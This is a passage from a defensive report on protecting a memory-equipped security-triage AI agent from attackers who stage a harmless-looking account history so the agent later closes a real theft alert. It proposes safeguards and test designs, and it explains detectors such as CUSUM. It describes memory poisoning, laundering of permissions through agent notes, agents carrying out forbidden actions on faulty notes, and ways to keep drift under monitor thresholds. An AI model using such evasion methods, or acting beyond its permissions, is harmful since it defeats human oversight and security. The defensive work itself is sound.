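An alert about certutil on a domain controller in June would not match the recorded target or date. If a thief used Eaton's password to attack the web server in March, the operator would not match, provided the firm can check the laptop and the key. Similarly, a note that the contractor checks the status of certain machines would not cover an upload, and a note that buyers read the catalogue site would not cover sending drawings there.

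Dropzone AI's search by meaning would probably still retrieve Eaton's note in June, so the fields help only if something compares them with the alert. Ordinary software should check each field and show the model which ones do not match.

Structured notes can also become wrong over time without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep notes on who was allowed to do what as permissions changed. Another model saw only the notes and decided whether to carry out requests. The table shows the cybersecurity results, averaged over seven note-keeping models and two deciding models.

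| How the model kept its notes | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 0.9% | 96.6% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 6.1% | 92.2% |
| Fixed fields, written once from the full history | 0.6% | 94.9% |
| Fixed fields, updated step by step | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| Fixed fields, rebuilt from the full history every third update | 6.6% | 92.7% |

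Fixed fields did worse than free text when the model updated them step by step. Across all the tasks, when a note wrongly showed an action as permitted, the deciding model carried it out 99% of the time. After the researchers corrected the notes, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

The main fault in the cybersecurity tasks was that real changes, such as a withdrawn permission, were never recorded in the notes. Telling the note-keeper to record only permissions from an authorised person raised forbidden actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more of its updates failed. Orrin should therefore store the analyst's fields exactly as written, without letting a model merge or rewrite them. Giving a permission an end date is also safer than relying on someone to delete the note, because the permission expires even if the update that should end it fails.

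Narrow notes take longer to write, and they stop matching when honest work changes. If the contractor starts maintaining a new machine, the agent will need a new note. No one has published a test of how well such notes work against a staged history, so the case for them rests on reasoning about what their fields do and on the errors that Cerruti and colleagues found.

### High-stakes actions judged without history

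A firm can also list actions that a good record never excuses. Orrin's list might include sending design files outside the firm, creating an administrator account, copying the password database and switching off logging. When an alert involves one of these, ordinary software withholds past verdicts, analysts' notes and the account's baseline from the agent. The agent then judges the upload as it would one from an account with no history.

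This works against a staged history of any length if the attack involves a listed action and raises an alert. It does not stop the preparation, because opening an unfamiliar folder would not be on the list. The list should describe results rather than tools, because intruders who could not upload the drawings to the catalogue site might email them instead.

Software outside the model has to enforce the rule. Microsoft's principles for safe memory include "Enforce boundaries outside the model", and Motwani's results for Llama and Terra show the risk of relying on labels alone. *MemLineage* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's tools, aiming to keep stored memories from triggering sensitive actions, such as payments, without authorisation. For a triage agent, closing an alert should also count as a sensitive action.

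The closest test on security alerts is of Canale's policy, which sends high-risk alerts to analysts whatever the model's output would be. Applying the policy before calling the model avoided 19% of the calls. But the policy relied on a risk score, and the system behind that score detected 88% of attacks of familiar types but only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for. A list of actions does not depend on the score, although the detection software must still raise an alert. Canale's attackers had no staged records, so the policy is untested against attackers who do.

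Orrin could keep the history and have the agent consult it after reaching a verdict, under a rule that history can change "benign" to "malicious" but never the reverse. The old theft could then still count against the upload, and so could the fact that none of the seventy earlier sessions included an upload.

### A first verdict without memory

For other alerts, the agent can investigate twice. In the first run, it has the alert and the usual tools but no past verdicts, notes or precedents, and it finishes by writing a verdict and listing anything it can't explain. In the second run, it also has the memory. If the agent calls the alert benign only in the second run, the memory probably changed the verdict, and Orrin can check whether the note covers the event.

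The runs need separate contexts, because a model that has read forty benign verdicts cannot reliably ignore them. In Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, warnings about past decisions reduced the influence of those decisions but did not remove it. The first run should include basic facts such as the contractor's role and contract, since Canale's model caught fewer attacks without information about employees. It should exclude the account's own baseline, which would indirectly bring back the seventy sessions.

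Researchers have used similar comparisons to find out when memory causes harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an optional check that attributes an unsafe answer to memory only if the same agent answers safely without it. *Visual Inception* (2026) proposes a defence for recommendation agents that removes one retrieved memory at a time and measures how much the output changes.

Removing one memory at a time would work badly at Orrin. If the agent drops one of forty near-identical sessions, the other thirty-nine still support the same verdict, so each session appears to have no influence. The comparison has to remove everything from the same account at once.

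A difference between the runs can also be due to chance. Canale found that Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same alert even on its most predictable setting, so a team should repeat a run before drawing conclusions from one disagreement.

Useful memories also cause disagreements, as when the agent would suspect a legitimate night session but a note leads it to correctly clear the session. Sending every disagreement to an analyst would bring back many of the false alarms that the memory was supposed to remove. This design shows which verdicts depend on memory, but it still needs a rule for deciding when that dependence is acceptable. Nobody appears to have tested the design on triage with a staged history.

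### A limit on what one entity can contribute

The forty closed alerts about the contractor can fill all five places for precedents in the agent's prompt. A simple limit of one place per entity would leave four for other cases. The agent would see the contractor's most similar session, with a note that there are 39 others like it. The old theft would then have a good chance of appearing, unless other contractors' harmless sessions took the remaining places. Orrin could also reserve one place for the most similar malicious case, though this would make the agent somewhat more suspicious of harmless alerts.

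Karunanidhi's experiments suggest why a fixed limit may work better than giving some memories a lower score. His system ranked memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. A memory from an untrusted source outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than:

**trust weight × difference in trust / similarity weight**

With the original weights, this threshold was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, so the trust score made almost no difference. Changing the weights raised the threshold to 0.54 and accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 47.5%. But when the correct answers came from an untrusted source, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because the system never retrieved them.

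Karunanidhi concludes that a system should limit the share of the prompt that untrusted memories can fill, though he did not build such a limit. Orrin would need to apply the limit to each entity's memories, whatever their source, because the contractor's sessions come from trusted logs. Teams can get part of the benefit by consolidating duplicate memories by hand, as Dropzone AI already advises its customers to do.

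A limit per entity depends on knowing which records belong together. When Canale removed the inventory that linked devices to their owners, a person's laptop and account became separate entities, and false alarms rose by 64%. Without such an inventory, Orrin's intruders would get two places in the prompt instead of one. Copies of a browser extension on forty computers should also count as one publisher's record.

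An account's own baseline needs another solution because the account supplies all the data. A peer-group baseline compares the contractor with other maintenance contractors, none of whom upload drawings. An attacker who controls a small share of the data can barely move an average, so one account would have little effect on a large group's baseline. But a small firm may have only three contractors, and their work may differ too much for a useful comparison.

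A frozen reference baseline is a copy of the baseline that changes only when a person approves an update. If Orrin had frozen one before the intrusion, it would show that the contractor's account had never been active at night. The live baseline can keep learning to limit false alarms, and comparing it with the frozen copy shows how much the account's behavior has changed. Somebody has to review the differences, most of which will be legitimate, and a copy made during an intrusion will include the intruders' behavior.

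### Approval before a lesson enters memory

Microsoft's triage agent already asks an analyst to preview and save each lesson. This step can stop planted text and mistaken generalisations, and it keeps the agent's own verdicts from automatically becoming precedents.

That last benefit may be the most valuable. Cerruti and colleagues added a record of each decision to the history that the note-keeping models worked from. The models then created 171 permission records that cited only these log lines, compared with four when the added lines had neutral content. Forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points, while permitted actions ended 14 points below the comparison group.

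Approval is weak against a staged history because the analyst checks whether the entry is true, and a staged entry can be true. A second analyst reviewing the week-three note would have called the same factory manager and heard the same answer, so more careful checking would only have made the firm more confident in the note.

The approval screen would be more useful if analysts used it to list what the note should never excuse, such as file transfers, new machines or activity after the contract ends. Microsoft comes close to this in its guidance, where it tells analysts to avoid "vague or universal statements" and to write only about the email under review.

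People also approve requests carelessly. In Motwani's simulation, no attack succeeded when the user rejected every bad request for confirmation. When the user approved half of them, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. The models that declined on their own to use untrusted memories produced no such requests, so a careless user did not make them more vulnerable.

Approved entries still need an end date. Motwani's system let untrusted memories expire after 20 sessions but kept confirmed ones indefinitely. Indefinite storage makes more sense for a record of a supplier's bank account than for one of a contractor's access.

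### Closing an alert only on evidence from the current event

Under this rule, the agent may use memory to decide where to look but not to justify closing the alert. To close it, the agent must find something about tonight's event that explains the suspicious part. For the upload, that might be a request from Orrin's engineers to send these drawings to this site. Seventy status checks and the note about night support would not count.

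This rule would catch the theft at Orrin even without narrow notes or a limit on precedents in the memory. It would miss a thief whose actions exactly matched an approved job, because the current evidence would also support the wrong verdict.

The attacker may also supply some of the evidence. For example, one cover story in Canale's tests cited a ticket number. The agent should therefore look up the ticket in a system that the suspicious account cannot edit, and check that it covers the action. Calling the contractor on a number already on file would also work, but replying to a message from the account would not.

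Ordinary software can check that the cited evidence exists. In Canale's tests, no model cited an event missing from the evidence it received. The model's stated confidence is a poorer safeguard. Canale's 90% confidence threshold never stopped the small models trained on past cases, because they reported 90% confidence in every answer.

AIDA, the triage system with a separate judge, comes closest to a tested version because it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Tsegai and colleagues report that it sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the older methods, which missed far more attacks. Since 18% of the alerts in that test were real attacks, most of the extra work was worth doing. A firm with fewer attacks would gain less from it. AIDA also has no memory of earlier alerts, so its judge was never tested with a long good record.

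### What this would cost Orrin

Suppose Orrin receives 10,000 alerts a month and memory helps the agent close 6,000 of them. If 4% of those 6,000 involve high-stakes actions, 240 need a fresh investigation, or about eight a day. The table is based on a person spending 15 minutes on each.

| Share of the 6,000 that needs a fresh investigation | Alerts a month | Alerts a day | Analyst hours a day |
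|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 240 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 600 | 20 | 5 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 200 | 50 |

At 4%, reviewing the alerts takes a quarter of one analyst's working day, or less if the agent can settle some of them from current evidence. But the list of high-stakes actions has to stay short. Every department can name something it considers critical, and at 25% the firm would need more than one extra analyst.

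Running all 10,000 alerts a second time without memory would cost much less in computing than in analysts' time. Canale paid about $2 for roughly 160 calls to Gemini 4, or a little over a cent each. If an investigation takes ten calls, the second run would cost about $1,200 a month. If memory changed the verdict on even a tenth of the 6,000 alerts, analysts would have 20 more cases a day.

Firms give an agent memory so that nobody has to establish the same harmless explanation twice. Requiring fresh evidence for every closure conflicts directly with that purpose, and so does sending every disagreement between the two runs to a person. Narrow notes also conflict with it if they are so specific that they never match another event. The high-stakes rule gives up the benefit of memory only for a few alerts. Limits on precedents give up very little of it, because the fortieth copy of a session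 adds almost no information beyond the first.

### An order of adoption

Orrin should begin with the short list of high-stakes actions and require current evidence before closing any alert about them. The two rules should be adopted together, because an agent without its history needs to know what counts as a good reason to close an alert. They take about two hours a day and protect the firm even if the memory already contains a staged history, which is hard to find by inspection because every entry in it is true.

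The limit on precedents should come next, along with a rule that the agent's closures do not become precedents without approval. Both are software changes that need little of the analysts' time, and they slow the growth of a staged record while the team works on older entries.

After that, analysts can start writing narrow notes with end dates. Rewriting the whole memory at once would be a large job, so they should first rewrite the notes that mention remote access, outside domains or administrators' tools, the ones an attacker would most like to use. The approval screen can require the same fields for every new note.

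A firm can add peer-group and frozen baselines next if it has enough comparable accounts and someone to review the differences. These baselines take longer to set up, and a frozen copy is most useful if the team has reason to think it predates any intrusion.

The memory-free first run should be the last design Orrin adopts as a routine check on ordinary alerts, because it has the least direct evidence behind it and could produce the most extra work. Orrin could start with a small random sample to estimate how many of its 6,000 closures depend on memory before paying to run every alert twice.

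## How can a team test its agent and notice the switch?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a security agent against a staged history, but a team can run one on its own agent. The team needs recorded alerts, a copy of the agent that cannot touch the live network, and a way to restore the agent's memory to a saved state. The test measures how many attacks a good record would hide. It can't show Orrin whether somebody is building such a record now, so the firm also needs alarms for familiar accounts and domains whose behaviour changes.

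### The same alert, judged twice

In a paired replay test, the agent judges each recorded alert both with its ordinary memory and with a staged history added, such as seventy harmless sessions by the account in the alert. Everything else stays the same. If the agent escalates an attack with its ordinary memory but closes it with the staged history, the added history is the most likely reason.

The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues shows how to make the isolated copy. They fed recorded logs into a separate monitoring system in time order, keeping the original times and machine names so that the agent could search the surrounding activity. They stored the correct answers where the agent could not reach them. Orrin could do the same with its own logs, but a pump maker will not have hundreds of real attack alerts, so it would have to add some from public recordings or an attack exercise it had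 authorised.

The staged history should enter the copy the way a real one would. The team replays the harmless sessions as log events, lets the agent triage any alerts they raise, and has an analyst correct its verdicts as usual. Writing notes directly into memory would be quicker but would bypass the rules that decide what the agent stores. The logs would also contain no sessions to support the notes, so an agent that checked them might become suspicious and look safer than it is.

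The team must also restore the agent's memory before each alert, or the verdict on one attack could become a precedent for the next. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, had a similar problem when they measured the value of memory for agents that handled refunds, IT faults and calendars. In early runs, some agents issued a refund during a session meant only to give them information. The later session, meant to test their memory, then counted as a success because the refund already existed. Mishra and Mishra changed the scoring to count only what an agent achieved during the test session.

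Adding seventy sessions also makes the memory larger, which could change verdicts regardless of what the sessions contain. A control with seventy sessions from an unrelated account would separate the effect of memory size from the effect of the account's history.

The team runs harmless alerts under the same conditions, plus one in which the memory is empty. Suppose the agent escalates 150 of 1,000 harmless alerts with an empty memory and 50 with its ordinary memory. Memory then spares analysts 100 false alarms. If Orrin changed the design and the agent missed fewer attacks but escalated 145 of the harmless alerts, the firm would lose nearly all of that reduction in false alarms.

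### Length, similarity and age

The team can repeat the test with different histories and plot the share of missed attacks against each setting.

| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Length | 0, 1, 5, 20 or 70 harmless sessions |
| Similarity to the attack | Same account only; same tool; same tool and destination; same action |
| Age of the latest session | One day, one month, six months or a year |

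The shape of each curve suggests where the weakness lies. If missed attacks rise until the history contains five sessions and then level off, the likely cause is that five precedents fill the agent's prompt. If they keep rising up to seventy sessions, the baseline may also be contributing. If the agent misses as many attacks with a year-old history as with a fresh one, it is ignoring the history's age.

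A realistic test of an old history should include the many other things an agent would have stored in the meantime, so changing the dates on a fresh history is not enough. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), agents created large volumes of new memories before and after the researchers planted an instruction. Memory systems differed substantially in how they retrieved the planted material, how far it spread and how much it affected the agent. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared five memory designs over a shorter and a longer history and reports that their ranking changed. A vendor's two-week trial may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour after a year.

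Testing every combination in the table would take 80 versions of the history. With 200 attack alerts and three runs of each, that is 48,000 investigations, or about $5,200 at the 10.9 cents per alert that AIDA cost Tsegai and colleagues. Starting from one standard history and changing one factor at a time takes 11 versions and costs about $720. The cheaper plan could miss effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as a short history that works only when it is fresh.

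The team should record whether the agent retrieved the staged entries before each verdict, because an agent can retrieve a record and not use it. In Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks, where a fact changed partway through, agents with search-based memory retrieved the correct value 55 times but acted on it only 30 times. At Orrin, an agent that read the contractor's history and still escalated the theft would have passed the test. If it escalated only because the search missed the history, a small change to the search could reverse the result.

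### An example with 200 attack alerts

Suppose the agent escalates 180 of 200 attack alerts with its ordinary memory and 150 with the staged history. Its miss rate rises from 10% to 25%. Because the agent judged the same alerts both times, the team can also see which verdicts changed.

| | Escalated with staged history | Closed with staged history |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated with ordinary memory** | 146 | 34 |
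| **Closed with ordinary memory** | 4 | 16 |

The agent lost 34 attacks that it had caught before and gained four that it had missed. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 38 changes. If the history had no effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic measures how uneven the split is:

**(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (34 − 4)² / (34 + 4) ≈ 23.7**

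Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 23.7 or more in about one in a million, so the history almost certainly changed the agent's verdicts.

A team could easily misread a smaller result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends deciding before the test how large a difference would change a decision, then calculating how many cases are needed to detect it. Suppose Orrin would redesign its agent if a staged history lost 5% of attacks and gained 1%. It would need about 290 attack alerts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 100 alerts, it could expect about five losses and one gain. The resulting statistic of 2.7 would not be significant, but it would not show that the agent was safe either.

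The average can also hide a serious weakness. If 40 of the 200 alerts were uploads, the history might have made the agent miss 30 of them, or three quarters, and hardly any other attacks. Attackers choose their method, so Orrin should check the results for each type of attack as well as the total.

Alerts from the same incident are not independent evidence. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, a single rule about failed web requests produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts. An agent that dismisses one of these may dismiss many others for the same reason, and McNemar's test would then overstate the evidence. Mishra and Mishra handled this by resampling whole groups of related tasks when they calculated their margins of error, and Orrin could resample whole incidents in the same way.

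### Why one run is not enough

McNemar's test treats each verdict as fixed (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026), so it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. When Canale compared alerts with and without planted text, about one verdict in ten changed for unrelated reasons. On 200 alerts, that much variation would change about 20 verdicts, with losses and gains roughly equal. The example had only four gains, which suggests that its verdicts varied less and that chance caused about four of the 34 losses.

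*CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports that a medical diagnosis system's accuracy on 624 patients changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points between some runs, even though the researchers had removed only parts that could not affect its ranking of diseases. Jarmak cites a larger study of coding agents in which single runs varied by 2.2 to 6 points. The 15-point drop in the example is well outside that range, but a 4-point drop would be within it. Orrin can measure its own agent's variation by running the ordinary-memory condition twice and comparing the results.

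Jarmak considers three runs of each condition a workable minimum, but small differences may take many more to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it would take about 21 runs of each version to detect the benefit of one model upgrade in coding agents, and 39 to 113 to tell similar agents apart.

The team should rebuild the staged history for some of these runs. All 200 verdicts in the second condition depend on the same stored entries, so if the agent happened to write one unusually broad note, that note could affect every verdict. Rerunning the alerts with the same memory would leave that note in place.

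Running the same 200 alerts three times does not give the team 600 independent pairs, because an alert that is easy in one run is usually easy in the others. For each alert, the team should calculate how often the agent escalated it under each condition, then compare those rates.

### Signs of a switch in live data

On the live network, nobody can compare the contractor's account with the same account minus its staged history. But to make the switch, the attackers usually have to do something they didn't do during the quiet period, and that change may be visible.

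One sign of the switch is a sudden rise in volume after a long quiet spell, which Liu and colleagues used to find aged domains. A team can look for the same sign in an account that reads thousands of files after months of inactivity, or one that sends several gigabytes after sending only short status reports.

A familiar tool may also have a new target or operator, as when the contractor's account first sent files to the catalogue site. Software that checks only the account and the tool would miss this, so it needs to check the destination, the files and the device too.

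New combinations are too common to justify an alarm each time. Canale ran the baselines on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included an authorised attack exercise. Legitimate users often logged in to machines they had never used before, and the detectors produced 32,000 novelty signals a day. The tested systems found the exercise only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

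A less obvious sign is a history that covers exactly the action now in question. Most people leave an untidy record, with mistyped passwords, wrong folders and weeks off. An attacker who wants to excuse one particular action may leave little besides activity that makes it look normal. If nearly everything the agent knows about an account supports closing the current alert, an analyst should find out when that record began and whether anyone has confirmed who was using the account. A tidy record is only a reason to look more closely, because legitimate programs such as nightly backups leave one too.

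*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows how badly such a sign can perform alone. The detector flagged agents that retrieved something from memory and then sent a message, a sequence that some memory attacks require. Harmless work often follows the same sequence, so the false alarm rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. A second check, for recipients outside the organisation, flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test.

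Leong also found that this kind of monitoring depends on what the logs contain. Some systems insert memories into the prompt automatically, without recording a retrieval. Orrin should log which memories the agent received for each verdict. Then, if Orrin discovers that the contractor's account was stolen, it can find every alert the agent closed with that account's history in the prompt.

Several weak signs about the same person or service are more useful together than any one alone. Canale simulated groups of three faint anomalies affecting the same person or service within a few hours. Fixed detection rules found 25% of the groups, while software that added up the warnings for each person or service found 70%, with about 30 false alarms a day.

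### Adding up small changes

Bhardwaj considers memory attacks hardest to detect when the agent behaves well for a long time before turning hostile, because finding them requires a statistical comparison with past behaviour. One way to make that comparison is change-point detection, which means looking for the moment when a series of measurements moves to a new level, even if no single measurement is extreme.

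CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a simple method that dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of how far measurements exceed their expected value, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation:

**new total = max(0, old total + measurement − expected value − allowance)**

The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset later increases. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

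Suppose the contractor's account normally uploads 20 MB a night, the allowance is 2 MB and the limit is 10 MB. Each night then adds the upload minus 22 MB to the running total.

| Night | Upload (MB) | Upload minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 26 | +4 | 9 |
| 8 | 25 | +3 | 12, alarm |

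A rule that allowed up to 30 MB a night would have accepted all eight uploads. CUSUM raises an alarm on the eighth night because the last four uploads were all somewhat high.

The method could also have caught the intruders exploring Orrin's network. If the real contractor connects to a new machine once every five nights, the expected value is 0.2 a night. With an allowance of 0.5, the intruders' planned pace of two new machines a night adds 1.3 to the total each night, and the total passes a limit of 5 on the fourth night. By then, the intruders would have reached only eight of the 140 machines.

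Intruders who knew the settings could stay within the allowance, but they could then send only 2 MB a night more than usual. The expected value must come from a period the team trusts, and it must not change automatically, or slowly growing uploads would raise it.

### The Boiling Frog Threshold

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested how well monitoring software notices gradual changes. The study used control agents for four simulated walking and running robots rather than security tools. For each robot, a separate model predicted its next sensor readings, and detectors checked for unusually large prediction errors. Hong left the readings alone for 300 steps, then began distorting them.

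When the distortion grew steadily, detectors almost never flagged a drift below a sharp threshold and almost always flagged one well above it. The threshold depended on the robot and the detector. On one robot, stricter settings on the same detector raised it more than tenfold.

No detector flagged a distortion that swung evenly up and down, however strong it was. Orrin's CUSUM has a similar weakness. If the intruders alternated between uploads of 30 MB and 10 MB, the running total would alternate between 8 and 0 and never reach the limit. They would send no more data than usual over time, but the other software would come to treat 30 MB uploads as normal.

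A one-legged robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm. At one level of distortion, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Similarly, a firm whose detector needs a week of data would get the alarm too late to stop a theft that takes one night.

Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without any drift. The method assumes that ordinary variation stays about the same over time, which was not true of the robots' prediction errors. CUSUM may not do as badly on nightly uploads, since its false alarm rate also depends on the allowance and the limit, whose values Hong does not report. But office activity is seldom steady either, since accounts departments are busier at the end of the month and factories close for holidays. Orrin should therefore try any detector on a long stretch of its own records before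 relying on it.

### Launches, new duties and migrations

Ordinary business can produce every sign described here. A supplier launches a product, and its quiet website suddenly gets heavy traffic. The contractor takes on a second factory and connects to forty new machines in a week. The IT department moves the firm's files to a new server, and everyone's familiar backup program sends a lot of data to a new destination.

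Canale measured the effect by adding a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to the simulated company. False alarms from behaviour baselines rose from 317 a day to 393. False alarms from software that combined several signals before raising an alarm rose only from 30 to 35, because a single new behaviour was usually not enough to trigger it. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the combined software found 44% of attacks after the changes, down from 49%.

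Combining signals works best when their harmless causes are unrelated. Suppose Orrin watches 2,000 accounts and domains, and on an average day 1% of them show an unusual volume and 1% show a new target. Either signal alone would give 20 alarms a day. If the two were independent, both would appear on the same account or domain only about once every five days. But a server migration causes both, so one involving 200 accounts could produce 200 alarms in a day.

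During a migration, Orrin could tell the software which accounts are moving, when, and to which server, so that an upload to any other destination still raises an alarm. Turning off the alarms instead would give attackers a week to make the switch. Comparing accounts also helps, because a migration changes many accounts in the same way on a planned date, while a stolen account usually changes alone.

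New duties are harder to recognise because they often affect only one person. If the contractor's nightly reports grew from 20 to 40 MB for a good reason, CUSUM would raise an alarm on the first night, and its total would keep growing until somebody raised the expected value. The analyst should first confirm the new duties with the factory, then raise the value only for the activity they explain.

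The team can also use the isolated copy to set the alarm limits. It can replay a year of records that includes known launches and migrations, add a simulated switch on different dates, and count the false alarms and the days until detection. A limit that detects the switch in two days but produces 50 false alarms a day would be useless to a team that can investigate only ten a day.
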